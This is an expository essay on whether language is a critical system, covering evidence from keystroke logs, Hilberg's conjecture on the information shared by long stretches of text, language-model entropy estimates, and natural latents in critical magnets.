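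A magnet is critical only at one temperature, so it would be strange if every writer happened to be at the equivalent of that temperature. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process*, proposes that writers bring their texts to a critical state by revising them. The idea comes from a model of a sandpile to which someone slowly adds grains. Wherever the slope becomes too steep, it collapses and can set off further collapses. The pile approaches a state with avalanches of many sizes without anyone adjusting a parameter. Mikhaylovskiy treats bursts of typing and revision as the avalanches.

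The evidence comes from the KLiCKe corpus, which contains keystroke logs for 4,992 English argumentative essays. Mikhaylovskiy replayed the keystrokes and reconstructed 4,781 of the essays exactly at every stage of writing. At each stage, he represented the words by embeddings, subtracted the text's average embedding, and compared the similarity of words a given distance apart with that of the same text's words in random order.

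In the finished essays, similarity fell roughly as a power law at intermediate distances and faster than a power law at longer ones. The correlation range grew from about 37 words in the shortest group of essays to about 71 in the longest. At a critical point, the size of a finite system limits the correlations, so their range should grow with the system. Mikhaylovskiy found that rescaling the distance axis by essay length to the power 0.44 brought the curves for different lengths much closer together.

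The growth of the range with essay length is weaker evidence for criticality than it may seem. In a standard finite magnet at its critical temperature, the range grows in proportion to the system's size, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. The exponent for essays is 0.44, so doubling an essay's length increases the range by only about 36%. That estimate comes from just five length groups, and leaving out one group at a time gave exponents from 0.36 to 0.57.

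Subtracting each text's own average also guarantees part of the result. After this step and the correction for random order, the excess similarities over all pairs of words in an essay add up to zero. Negative values at longer distances must therefore balance the positive ones at short distances, whatever process produced the text, and in a longer text the values can stay positive over greater distances. Mikhaylovskiy reports that the main results hold with other estimators, but acknowledges that the values at the longest distances are sensitive to subtracting the average.

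The same effect complicates the finding that correlations emerge during writing. In 612 essays with final lengths of 250 to 349 words, the similarity at distances of 32 to 63 words was negative after 20% of the writing time and positive by 60%. If people write at a steady pace, an essay has only 50 to 70 words at the 20% point. Distances of 32 to 63 words then reach from one end of the text to the other, where the balancing negative values should appear.

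### What "restoring" means in the keystroke study

The central claim is about what happens when a text departs from the usual pattern. Mikhaylovskiy reduced each stage of an essay to one number, x, which measures how far the shape of its similarity curve is from the shape typical of finished essays. An x of zero means that the distance is typical for finished essays of that length. "Restoring" means that the higher x is, the more it tends to fall next:

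average change in x ≈ −κx, with κ > 0.

The estimated slope was −0.81 over 106,353 short periods of writing. For 292,899 individual revisions, the slope was −0.06 when a revision changed five characters and −0.13 when it changed twelve, so larger revisions were followed by a stronger return towards the typical value.

A simpler explanation for the negative slopes is regression to the mean. If a measurement of x is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, even if the text hasn't changed in any relevant way. Mikhaylovskiy estimated how much of this error successive versions of the text share and corrected for it, and the slopes stayed negative. For short periods of writing, however, the correction failed in the full model, and only a version of the model without the link between activity and restoring gave a usable estimate. He describes the correction as conditional on a model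 of the errors, so it doesn't exclude every source of regression to the mean.

Even with perfect measurements, a negative slope would not show that the state is critical. If x varied randomly around 0, with each value independent of the last, a value of 3 would on average be followed by 0. The average change would be −3, so the slope would be −1. Any quantity that fluctuates within limits has a negative slope, including one whose correlations decay exponentially. Larger revisions should also have steeper slopes in ordinary writing, because replacing more of a text makes its new state depend less on its old one. And because the target is the typical finished essay, drafts would on average move toward it whether or not finished essays were critical.

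The evidence for avalanches is also weak. The power law for the size of typing bursts describes only the largest 1,086 of about 5.3 million bursts, and a lognormal distribution (in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve) remains plausible for them. Mikhaylovskiy concludes that the data support regulation towards an empirical pattern but don't single out self-organized criticality as the explanation. He adds that a causal claim would need an experiment that changes how much people revise independently of the state of their text. Until someone runs such an experiment, the study is better evidence that writers converge on a usual kind of essay than that they converge on a critical point.

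### Whether a power law makes language critical

Lin and Tegmark call natural language "a critical system", using the word for any power-law decay of correlations. For a physicist, a critical point also separates two phases, one with exponential decay and the other with a plateau. None of these measurements of human writing varies a control parameter and finds a transition between two such phases. A power law alone is poor evidence for a transition, because Kühn and Rosenow obtained power laws at every temperature they tried, and the model of bursts has no phase transition.

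The similarity between text and the Ising magnet is also weak evidence. Lin and Tegmark's exponent of about 1/2 matches the two-dimensional magnet at its critical temperature, and they wonder whether this is a sign of universality. But they acknowledge that their grammars can produce any exponent, and the novels gave many different ones.

The evidence that the decay is slow is stronger than the evidence that it follows a power law. In novels, correlations at distances of thousands of characters rule out a single exponential with a range of a few words, but a sum of several exponentials, with separate scales for sentences, scenes and chapters, could stay close to a power law over the same range. In Wikipedia, a change of slope between short and long distances would also be hard to see, because the data stop at 256 tokens and the fit has three adjustable parameters.

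A power law plus a plateau is the most important alternative. Suppose the true information at distance r is 1/r + 0.01, where 1 is roughly what neighbouring words share. At distance 1,000, about nine-tenths of the information belongs to the plateau. Subtracting the plateau is correct if it comes from the estimator, but the correction of Chen and colleagues would also remove a plateau that comes from the language, genre or subject of the document, leaving a perfect power law. A real plateau is information that all parts of a document share, however far apart they are, so it is the closest thing in text to the conserved quantities of the Telephone theorem.

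## How much two long stretches of text share

The information that two words share is a poor guide to how much one chapter shares with the next. The two Gaussian families of Chen and colleagues have the same decay exponent but very different bipartite information, the information that two adjacent halves share. Bipartite information sets the minimum size of a sufficient summary. Most attempts to estimate it in real text test a conjecture from 1990.

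### Hilberg's conjecture

In 1951, Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of an English text after reading the letters before it. He used their guesses to estimate how uncertain the next letter remained. As Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy recount in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026), this uncertainty fell until readers had seen about 100 letters. Shannon supposed that its lower limit was somewhere between 0.6 and 1.0 bits per letter.

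Wolfgang Hilberg, a German engineer, drew a different conclusion from the same data. According to *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011), he replotted Shannon's graph on logarithmic axes, saw a dozen points close to a straight line, and conjectured that the entropy of a block of N characters grows roughly as √N. If that is true, the uncertainty about the next character falls toward zero as 1/√N. A reader with 1 bit of uncertainty after 100 characters would have 0.1 bits after 10,000.

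Few researchers now accept this version, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes it as too strong. The relaxed conjecture allows every symbol to bring a fixed amount of fresh uncertainty, h, however much text comes before it:

H(N) = hN + AN^β, with β between 0 and 1.

Here H(N) is the entropy of N symbols and A is a constant. This is the formula of Bialek and colleagues with a power law as the part that grows more slowly than N, so the bipartite information is

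2H(N) − H(2N) = (2 − 2^β)AN^β.

The relaxed conjecture is therefore about what neighbouring stretches of text share, and it can hold even if every line stays unpredictable.

### Estimates from guessing and compression

Hilberg estimated β at about 0.5 from passages of up to 100 characters. That is about the length of one sentence, so the estimate is very weak evidence about chapters.

Later estimates used file compression. A compression program shortens a file by exploiting its regularities, and the compressed size overestimates the entropy on average. To estimate how much information two halves of a text share, one compresses each half and the whole text separately, then subtracts the compressed size of the whole from the sum of the compressed sizes of the halves. Łukasz Dębowski did this with Lempel–Ziv compression, which replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies, and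 found exponents of about 0.94 to 0.95.

These exponents are probably too high. Chen and colleagues argue that no program compresses language perfectly, so the compressed size grows faster than the entropy, which raises the exponent. Lufkin and colleagues add that the exponents hardly varied between collections of text and that the method assumed, as Hilberg originally conjectured, an entropy rate of zero.

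A control experiment in *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) raises a more serious problem. For a source with a fixed number of unknown parameters, the true shared information grows only logarithmically, yet Lempel–Ziv compression gave roughly a power law for both that source and text. Another code, the switch distribution, gave logarithmic growth for the artificial source and a power law for text. That comparison is better evidence for the relaxed conjecture than the exponent of 0.95.

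Compression programs also start with no knowledge of the language, as Scheibner, Smith and Bialek point out in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025). While compressing the first half of an English book, the program learns common English words, which then help it compress the second half. The method counts this as information the halves share, although a reader who already knew English would learn none of it from the first half.

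This problem also affects an exponent of about 0.8, estimated using a program that predicts each character from the few before it. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, reports that the value is stable across collections of billions of tokens and across languages with very different scripts, and he considers it a plausible universal of language. But Lufkin and colleagues object that the experiment kept the context short and varied how much data the program had seen. If they are right, the exponent describes how fast a program learns a language rather than how much a longer passage reveals about what follows it.

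A third approach estimates mutual information from samples, without a compression program. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Lu and colleagues used a neural network and a nearest-neighbour method on texts of up to 200 tokens and found an exponent of 0.82. In their results, the first 50 tokens of a text shared more information with the next 50 than with the next 150, which is impossible because the next 150 include those 50. Errors that depend on text length can easily distort an exponent, so this estimate deserves little weight.

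### A language model in place of the true distribution

Chen and colleagues avoided the learning problem by using a model that had already learned the language, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They applied it to Wikipedia and PG19, a collection of old books. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities determine a text's code length, the number of bits needed to encode it. A token with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits.

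The direct estimate of the information shared by two halves of a text is the model's code length for the second half alone minus its code length for the second half given the first. If the second half takes 5,000 bits alone and 4,000 given the first half, the estimate is 1,000 bits.

These models treat any input as the start of a text, but the second half of a text often starts mid-sentence. The models therefore assign too little probability to its first few tokens, which inflates the estimate. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues relied mainly on counts of token pairs in the collection for the first two tokens. The correction made a difference only for short texts.

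The second estimator, vCLUB, compares how probable a second half is after its own first half with how probable second halves from other texts are after that same first half. It never uses the probability of a second half without a first half before it. If the model's probabilities are close to the true ones, vCLUB gives an upper bound on the mutual information.

Both estimators showed power-law growth across thousands of tokens. Lufkin and colleagues estimated exponents of about 0.57 to 0.76, depending on the model, the collection and the estimator. When Chen and colleagues cut texts into unequal parts, the direct estimator gave exponents from 0.67 to 0.83, and vCLUB gave somewhat lower ones, about 0.6 to 0.78.

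The fitted curves give roughly 2,000 bits of shared information between two unequal parts of a 4,096-token text. Two adjacent stretches of 1,000 spins along a line in a critical magnet share about one bit, and the two halves of a text from Kühn and Rosenow's grammar share at most four. Pairwise correlations in natural language decay slowly, as they do in these systems, but the two parts of a natural text share far more information.

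### Which way the errors go

The direct estimator is guaranteed to be exact only if the model's probabilities are the true ones. Any other probabilities make the code longer on average, and the estimate is off by the extra length for the second half alone minus the extra length for the second half given the first. Suppose two halves share 1,000 bits. If the model's errors add 50 bits when it scores the second half alone and 200 bits when it scores it given the first half, the estimate is 1,000 + 50 − 200 = 850 bits.

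Chen and colleagues expect errors of this kind to make the estimates too low for long texts, because using thousands of earlier tokens well is harder than predicting a passage by itself. The problem with mid-sentence starts makes the estimates too high for short texts. Together, these errors make the estimates rise too slowly with length, so the true exponent would be higher than the measured one.

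Results from other models fit this explanation. The smaller Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3 Base both gave lower estimates for long texts. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the Llama model had less training on long texts, and DeepSeek was trained on unrelated documents joined together, with nothing to stop it from using one to predict the next. Even the Llama 3.1 70B curve was closer to a power law than to a logarithm.

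But memorized books could cause an error in the opposite direction. Training data drawn from a large part of the internet probably includes many of the books in PG19. A longer first half makes a book easier to recognize, and the model may then predict the second half partly from memorized text. The estimate would include memorized information that no reader could infer from the first half, and this contribution could grow with length. Repeating the measurement on books published after the model's training would show how much this matters. Until then, an exponent between 0.6 and 0.8 seems reasonable, but it is hard to say whether the true value is higher or lower than the measured one.

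### How large the summary would have to be

If the relaxed conjecture holds, the exponent makes a large difference for long texts. The table gives N^β for three of the estimates, ignoring the constant in front, with its percentage of N in brackets.

| Exponent β | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| 0.8 | 1,600 (16%) | 63,000 (6%) |
| 0.95 | 6,300 (63%) | 500,000 (50%) |

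For adjacent stretches of text, the relaxed conjecture therefore rules out summaries whose size is fixed or grows only logarithmically, whichever exponent is right. It leaves only the weakest version of abstractability, in which the size of the summary relative to the text shrinks toward zero as the text gets longer.

In a two-dimensional magnet, the information shared by the two halves also grows as a power of the number of spins, because a bigger magnet has a longer boundary between its halves. A text is one-dimensional, so the boundary between its halves is a single point however long they are. The growth in text must therefore come from dependence that reaches further back as the text gets longer.

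The million-symbol column is an extrapolation, since Chen and colleagues measured only thousands of tokens. Lufkin and colleagues extended the test to longer documents with a different method. They measured how much the code length of a 32-token passage fell when the model could read twice as much of the preceding text. If the dependence has the same form at every scale, the gain from each doubling is 2^(β−1) times the gain from the previous one. With β = 0.8, each doubling helps 87% as much as the last, and with β = 0.5, 71% as much.

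These gains shrink for any single token, but a longer stretch has more tokens that benefit, so the total keeps growing. If each doubling helped a token only half as much as the last, the two effects would balance and the total would grow logarithmically. Using four Qwen and Llama models, Lufkin and colleagues found gains at every length they measured, and the gains followed the predicted pattern.

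### A growing stock of facts

A summary of 63,000 bits could be a long list of simple items. Dębowski proposed an artificial text with this property, the Santa Fe process. Every statement in the text has the form "fact number k is true" or "fact number k is false". Independent coin flips decide in advance which facts are true. At each step, the process picks a number k at random and states correctly whether fact k is true. Dębowski calls the list of facts "knowledge" and the sequence of numbers "narration".

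*There Are Fewer Facts Than Words* (2022) describes such facts as independent of one another, elementary (each has only two possible values) and persistent (the text describes them faithfully at any point). Persistence creates the long-range dependence, because the first statement of a fact adds one bit of information and later statements add none, however far away they are.

The power law comes from how often each fact appears. Suppose the probability of picking fact k is proportional to k^(−a), with a greater than 1. This resembles Zipf's law, the observation that a few words are very common and most are rare. In N statements, the facts likely to appear are those with a probability above about 1/N, so their number grows as N^(1/a). Two adjacent stretches share one bit for each fact that both mention, so the information they share also grows as N^(1/a). The exponent β is therefore 1/a, and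 a = 1.25 gives β = 0.8.

For a = 1.25, two stretches of 10,000 statements share about 560 bits, and two stretches of a million share about 22,000 bits. Yet the structure is very simple, because the process picks every fact number independently of the others. Dębowski stresses that a text can require a large memory without having a complex structure.

The Santa Fe process also shows why the size of a sufficient summary can be a misleading measure of what is useful. With a = 1.25, the 1,000 most common facts account for about 85% of all statements, so a summary of those facts would let a reader check most of what comes later. But it contains at most 1,000 of the 22,000 bits that two stretches of a million statements share, or less than 5%. Most of the shared information is about facts that come up rarely. Knowing a common fact in advance saves only one bit, because the second stretch soon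 states it anyway.

According to Dębowski's *Bounds for Algorithmic Mutual Information and a Unifilar Order Estimator* (2020), the number of facts one can predict from a text grows roughly no faster than the information its halves share, which grows roughly no faster than the number of distinct words detectable in the text. These "words" are strings that an algorithm finds because they recur, so they need not match dictionary words. The relation is consistent with the exponents, since the ordinary vocabulary of novel-length texts grows roughly as N^0.8. But it gives only upper limits on the number of facts, so rapid growth in vocabulary or shared information doesn't show that the number of facts in real texts also grows.

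The amount shared also depends on which facts the reader already knows. Someone who knew the entire list in a Santa Fe process would learn nothing about the second stretch from the first. *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) makes the same point more generally, attributing most of the shared information to identifying which of many possible sources produced the text. A compression program starts with no facts, whereas a large language model starts with facts from its training, such as that Paris is in France. The shared information that Chen and colleagues measured should therefore consist more of facts specific to a document, such as who has inherited the house or which meaning of a term the author has adopted.

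### What distant text helps to predict

To see what a model gains from distant text, Scheibner and colleagues gave four language models long strings of English and recorded the code length of each token. On a large collection of web pages, the average code length kept falling as the preceding text grew to about 10,000 characters, and three of the four models agreed almost exactly beyond 1,000. The average code length also kept falling in Wikipedia, but it seemed to level off in poetry.

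The fall is much slower than Hilberg's square root would predict from short texts, although Scheibner and colleagues note that it is compatible with an entropy rate of zero. In their experiment, tokens with more context also came later in the string, so part of the fall could be because later passages are easier to predict. Lufkin and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the same tokens with shorter and longer contexts.

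With more context, the model predicted a growing share of tokens with near certainty, while its uncertainty about the others fell slightly. Each effect accounted for about half of the total decline. One would expect near certainty when a text repeats a name, phrase or fact, which fits Dębowski's account. But web pages also repeat menus, legal notices and standard wording, which would produce near certainty too.

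A shared topic should also be detectable in single characters. Scheibner and colleagues measured the two-point mutual information between characters in the web pages, which fell as r^(−0.12) over at least a hundredfold range of distances. Increasing the distance tenfold therefore removes only 24% of the information. Decay this slow is hard to distinguish from the plateau one would expect in a collection of very different documents. In Wikipedia, the mutual information was smaller and seemed to drop more abruptly beyond about 1,000 characters.

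Scheibner and colleagues consider two explanations for the falling code length. In one, characters thousands of places apart influence each other directly. In the other, all parts of a text depend on a hidden variable, such as its subject, which the model estimates more accurately with more text. They point out that without a plateau, knowing the hidden variable must leave very little uncertainty, less than half a bit per character.

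If the hidden variable were a fixed set of numbers, more context would also stop improving predictions quite soon. Not knowing K numbers exactly adds about 0.72K/N bits per token after N tokens, and this excess halves each time the context doubles. The gains that Lufkin and colleagues found shrink more slowly. A hidden variable could still explain them if longer texts reveal more and more of its components, as they do in the Santa Fe process. The second explanation is then very similar to Dębowski's, with the list of facts as the hidden variable.

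### What would remain across a gap

A gap of fixed length can't stop bipartite information from growing, but the effect of a gap as long as the stretches themselves is less obvious.

The relaxed conjecture gives part of the answer. Take three consecutive stretches of N symbols each. For a reader who already knows the middle stretch, the first one still adds

(2 × 2^β − 1 − 3^β)AN^β

bits about the third. With β = 0.8, this is 29% of what two adjacent stretches share, and with β = 0.5 it is 16%. It also grows as the same power of N. If the power law holds exactly, then, very distant text keeps adding information that nearer text doesn't contain, and the amount has no upper limit.

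The information that the first stretch shares with the third is different from the information it adds about the third when the middle stretch is already known. Two runs of a million tosses of a coin with unknown bias share about 8.9 bits, whatever the gap between them. If a middle run of the same length is known, the first run adds only about 0.2 bits about the third, because the middle run already reveals nearly everything about the bias. The first stretch can also add more than it shares with the third, if it helps to predict the third only in combination with the middle one.

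In the Santa Fe process, the order of the statements doesn't matter, so a gap between two stretches doesn't reduce the information they share. Two stretches of a million statements share about 22,000 bits even if a billion statements lie between them. If real texts worked like this, distant parts of a long text would share a summary whose size grows as a power of their length, which is the most serious challenge that text could pose to abstractability. In a critical magnet, by contrast, two blocks separated by several times their own width share information about only a few numbers.

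Real texts probably lie between these cases. Some facts last for a whole novel, such as who is whose brother, while others matter for a single scene, and the bursts of "prince" in *War and Peace* suggest that much of the dependence is of this temporary kind. We can't work out how much from the exponents that Chen and colleagues found, because they measured only adjacent stretches. A more direct test would give a model one stretch of a book and then a distant one, omitting the text between them. It would compare the code length of the distant stretch with its code length after a stretch from another book. If the difference still grew as a power of the stretches' length when the omitted text was several times longer than either stretch, distant parts of a book would share more than a short summary.

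## Whether a natural latent exists when correlations decay slowly

Two observers could each summarize a region in a few numbers but choose different numbers, so a small summary isn't necessarily a shared concept. The natural abstraction hypothesis also claims that different minds arrive at roughly the same summaries. Wentworth's current argument for this convergence relies on natural latents, and the two conditions that define a natural latent can be hard to satisfy together when correlations decay slowly.

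### The two conditions and what they guarantee

A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that isn't directly observed, such as the bias of a coin. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) set two conditions on a latent Λ for two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Mediation requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given Λ. The mediation error is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information the parts still share once Λ is known. Redundancy requires each part alone to determine Λ. The redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one part. Λ is an exact natural latent if both errors are zero and an approximate one if both are small.

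Temperature is an approximate natural latent for distant chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk give no information about those in another.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. If Alice's latent Λ_A has redundancy error ε_red and Bob's latent Λ_B has mediation error ε_med, then

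H(Λ_A|Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Each part reveals Alice's latent, so the parts share that information. Bob's latent accounts for nearly everything they share, so it determines Alice's latent up to the stated error. If both latents are natural, each nearly determines the other.

This guarantee also requires redundancy. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ trivially screens off X₁ from X₂, or he could use X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of whichever mediator Bob chooses, X₁ and X₂ must each determine her latent on their own.

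Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The two results usually match, and seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

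### Noisy copies of a hidden bit

Redundancy often fails for small parts. Suppose a machine flips a fair coin, hides the result, and sends each of several parts a copy that is right 75% of the time, with independent errors. The hidden bit mediates perfectly, because the copies are independent given that bit. But a single copy leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about it, so redundancy fails badly. The theorem's upper bound on uncertainty is then 1.62 bits, which is uninformative because a one-bit variable can have at most 1 bit of uncertainty.

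Larger parts can fix this. If each part receives 25 independent copies, the majority is right 99.7% of the time. The remaining uncertainty, averaged over all possible splits between the two values, is about 0.015 bits.

| Copies in each part | Majority is right | Uncertainty about the hidden bit | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.81 bits | 1.62 bits |
| 5 | 90% | 0.39 bits | 0.77 bits |
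| 25 | 99.7% | 0.015 bits | 0.03 bits |

*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal companion to the theory, uses the same remedy. Three tosses of a biased coin have no natural latent because one toss gives too little information about the bias, but the bias is an approximate natural latent for two batches of 500 tosses.

The remedy works only if the errors are independent. If each part instead contains 25 identical duplicates of a single copy that is right 75% of the time, the part is 25 times larger but the uncertainty is still 0.81 bits. Errors near the root of a tree have a similar effect.

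### Why exact natural latents are rare

According to Wentworth and Lorell, two parts have an exact natural latent if and only if they are independent given a quantity that each part determines exactly. The Telephone theorem has the same deterministic constraint. A discussion under *Natural Latents: The Math* explains that this constraint requires some combinations of outcomes to be impossible. If a state of X₁ and a state of X₂ can occur together, both must give the same value of the latent, so if every combination can occur, the latent has only one value. Conditioning on a constant changes nothing, so the parts are independent given such a latent only if they were independent to begin with.

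In an Ising magnet above absolute zero, every arrangement of spins has nonzero probability. Dependent blocks of a finite magnet therefore have no exact natural latent in any phase, whether correlations decay quickly or slowly.

By the same reasoning, a compact summary needn't be a natural latent. In Kühn and Rosenow's grammar, the two halves of a text share at most four bits, and the hidden symbol at the top of each half can be determined from that half. But all 256 pairs of top symbols can occur, so only a constant can be computed exactly from each half alone. One reader could summarize the shared information with the left symbol and another with the right, and neither could exactly derive the other's summary from their own.

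*Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, relates the two conditions to older measures of common information. Peter Gács and János Körner measured how much two observers can each compute alone and be certain to agree on. Aaron Wyner measured how much information a variable must carry to make the observations independent. The mutual information is at least as large as the first measure and at most as large as the second. An exact natural latent requires all three to be equal, and the post notes that this fails for generic distributions. A follow-up, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, adds that one percent of noise destroys the equality. The practical question is therefore how large the errors are and whether larger blocks reduce them.

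### A magnet in three regimes

*The Concepts* describes the natural latents of the Ising model on either side of the critical temperature. In the disordered phase, distant blocks are almost independent, so the natural latent is "empty", meaning a constant. Its redundancy error is zero, and its mediation error is the information the blocks share, which shrinks exponentially with distance.

In the ordered phase, the natural latent is the common direction of the spins, which is one bit. At 5% below the critical temperature, the model's exact solution gives an average spin of 0.83 along the common direction, so a single spin matches that direction about 92% of the time and leaves 0.42 bits of uncertainty about it. Fluctuations around the common direction have a finite correlation length, so a large block acts like many nearly independent readings of it. The mediation and redundancy errors both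 fall towards zero as the blocks grow and move apart.

That account doesn't cover the critical temperature. The following heuristic estimate, which is not a published theorem, extends it using the decay law for spins. For two square blocks of side ℓ whose centres are a distance r apart, averaging the r^(−1/4) correlation over all pairs of spins gives a correlation between the block averages of about 0.81(ℓ/r)^(1/4). When the centres are three block widths apart, this is 0.61, whether the blocks are a hundred sites wide or a million.

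If we treat the two blocks' averages as jointly normally distributed, they share 0.34 bits of information. Someone who knows one block's average still has about 0.80 bits of uncertainty about whether the other block points mostly up or down, almost the same as after seeing a single copy that is right 75% of the time. Enlarging the blocks doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the distance between them and the size of the fluctuations grow too.

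| Regime | Candidate latent | Mediation error as blocks and distance grow together | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disordered | Constant | Falls to zero | Zero |
| Ordered | Common direction | Falls to zero | Falls to zero |
| Critical | Constant | Stays near 0.34 bits | Zero |
| Critical | Direction of one block | Stays near 0.14 bits | Stays near 0.80 bits |

Choosing a different latent probably wouldn't help. If each block nearly determines the latent, then some function of one block almost always equals some function of the other. The correlation between these functions must be close to one unless they are almost constant, in which case the latent can't explain the information the blocks share. At the critical point, the strongest correlation between any function of one block and any function of the other depends only on the ratio r/ℓ, so it can't approach one as the blocks grow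 at a fixed ratio.

The two classical measures show the same gap. For two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.61, the mutual information is 0.34 bits. The Gács–Körner measure is zero because the observers can't separately compute anything informative that they are certain to agree on, while a third variable that fully explains the dependence between the two must carry at least 1.03 bits.

Slow decay doesn't always cause this problem. In the ordered phase of a three-dimensional magnet whose spins can point in any direction, correlations also follow a power law, but a block's average direction deviates from the common direction by only about ℓ^(−1/2), so larger blocks determine the common direction more precisely. Each doubling of ℓ adds about one bit to the information distant blocks share about it. The shared information that the common direction doesn't explain stays roughly constant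 at a fixed ratio r/ℓ, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the total as ℓ grows. In the critical Ising magnet, no component of the shared information grows this way.

### Phase changes as changes of variable

*The Concepts* proposes that a phase change is defined by a change in which variables are natural latents. When a magnet's common direction flips from up to down, the latent only takes a new value, whereas cooling the magnet through its critical temperature changes the latent from a constant to the common direction. The estimates above are consistent with this for large blocks on either side of the transition, but they suggest that neither the constant nor the common direction works well as a latent at the transition.

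A reader commenting on *The Concepts* recalled noting, while studying a textbook on complex systems, that the usual abstractions seem to break down at critical points. The reader linked this to correlations whose range becomes infinite and to large-scale restructuring. This seems right in one respect for the critical magnet, because two distant blocks no longer have the same average, although the block average is still the best short summary of what a distant block shares.

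The same reader gave freezing water as an example of a phase change that simplifies the description. But freezing is an abrupt transition without a critical point, so one set of latents can replace another without the system passing through a state with correlations on every scale. Only continuous transitions require the system to pass through such a state.

### One latent for each scale

A defender of natural latents could say that a critical system has many, one for each scale. A single latent for the whole system, the simplest alternative, fails even if the redundancy condition is weakened. *The Concepts* mentions a weaker version in which the latent must be recoverable when any one part is ignored, rather than from any one part alone. The average spin of a large region satisfies this, since no single small block affects it much, but it doesn't mediate. Suppose two blocks of side 10 are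 30 sites apart in a region 1,000 sites wide. By the same kind of estimate, knowing the region's average lowers the correlation between the blocks only from 0.61 to about 0.43. The remaining correlation comes from fluctuations of intermediate size.

We can account for those fluctuations by adding averages over patches of side 2, 4, 8 and so on. A lattice a million sites wide has only about 20 such patch sizes. Any two blocks would depend on each other mainly through patches large enough to contain both, much as two leaves of a tree depend on each other through their common ancestor.

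This greatly improves mediation and keeps the number of levels small, although each level has many patches. It doesn't restore redundancy, because a block gives only partial information about the average of the larger patch that contains it. At the critical point, the average over one quarter of a square has a correlation of 2^(−1/8), or 0.92, with the average over the whole square. After ten doublings of the side, the correlation falls to 0.42.

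These figures also measure how closely two agents would agree. If one tracks blocks of side 100 and the other tracks blocks of side 200 around them, their variables are similar but not equivalent. Nothing in the physics favours either size, or squares over circles. Jenner and colleagues include in the hypothesis the claim that the abstractions most minds use form a roughly discrete set. If the set were continuous, one mind could track a gear's speed, another its temperature, and others any mixture of the two. The choice of scale at a critical point is similarly continuous. In the ordered phase, the choice hardly matters, because blocks of every large size give the same bit.

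Agents that have agreed on a scale are more likely to choose the same variable. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's network learned the same block average that physicists had chosen by hand. *Certifying Learned Variables* (2026), a paper in the philosophy of physics, uses a neural network's recovery of a standard Ising block rule as an example. It concludes that the evidence justifies relying on such a variable within its domain, but leaves open the stronger claim that the variable corresponds to something real. It doesn't extend even the weaker conclusion to "softness", a variable that researchers use for glass-forming liquids.

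### Approximate latents with a stated error

The theorem also holds when the errors are large, so another response is to report the errors and accept a weaker guarantee. For the critical magnet, a constant latent has a mediation error of about 0.34 bits when the blocks are three block widths apart, 0.17 at ten and 0.05 at a hundred. An agent that can tolerate an error of 0.05 bits can treat blocks a hundred widths apart as independent.

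However, a latent can have a small error in bits and still capture none of the information the parts share. At a hundred block widths, the blocks share only about 0.05 bits, and a constant latent discards all of it. Two agents would agree on this latent only because it contains no information. The error should therefore be compared with the information the parts share, and by that measure the constant fails at every distance.

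Dębowski's Santa Fe process, the artificial text made of statements about a fixed list of facts, shows the same trade-off with a much larger latent. With exponent a = 1.25, a stretch of a million statements mentions each of the 3,000 most common facts about ten times or more. The truth values of those facts have a redundancy error of about 0.01 bits, so readers of different stretches would almost certainly agree on them. But two such stretches share about 22,000 bits, so the 3,000 facts leave about 19,000 bits unexplained. Adding rarer facts reduces the mediation error but raises the redundancy error, because one reader or the other will have missed some of them.

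Agreement can also fail when the agents' predictions differ slightly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes two agents who watch a channel with a million-bit input and a million-bit output. The first is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the second is almost certain that the two are independent. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2^(−50), so about 50 bits of evidence would bring either agent to the other's view. The first agent's natural latent is nevertheless the whole million-bit message, while the second's is a constant, both with errors of about a billionth of a bit.

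One reader replied that such jumps should be expected at phase changes, but hoped that the points where they occur would be rare. A magnet near its critical temperature seems to be an example. If one agent estimates that its temperature is 0.1% above the critical value and another estimates that it is 0.1% below, they would make nearly identical predictions about any small patch. But for blocks many thousands of sites wide, the first would use a constant as its latent and the second would use the common direction of the spins.

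The post suggests a partial fix, in which the latent is a copy of the system with each part redrawn at random given the others. In the channel example, the agents then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies, though they still disagree about which values are likely. The post also proves a more general bound but calls it mediocre, because the bound worsens as the number of parts grows.

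### Plateaus at finite distance

Jenner and colleagues suggest looking for distances over which information stays nearly constant, instead of taking the limit of infinite distance. They sketch an argument for why such plateaus should exist. Suppose n variables together carry information about a target, and we remove them one at a time. The total information lost can't exceed the target's entropy, so at least one removal must lose no more than that entropy divided by n. At that step, what remains is nearly redundant. They conjecture that interesting abstractions are found at such plateaus.

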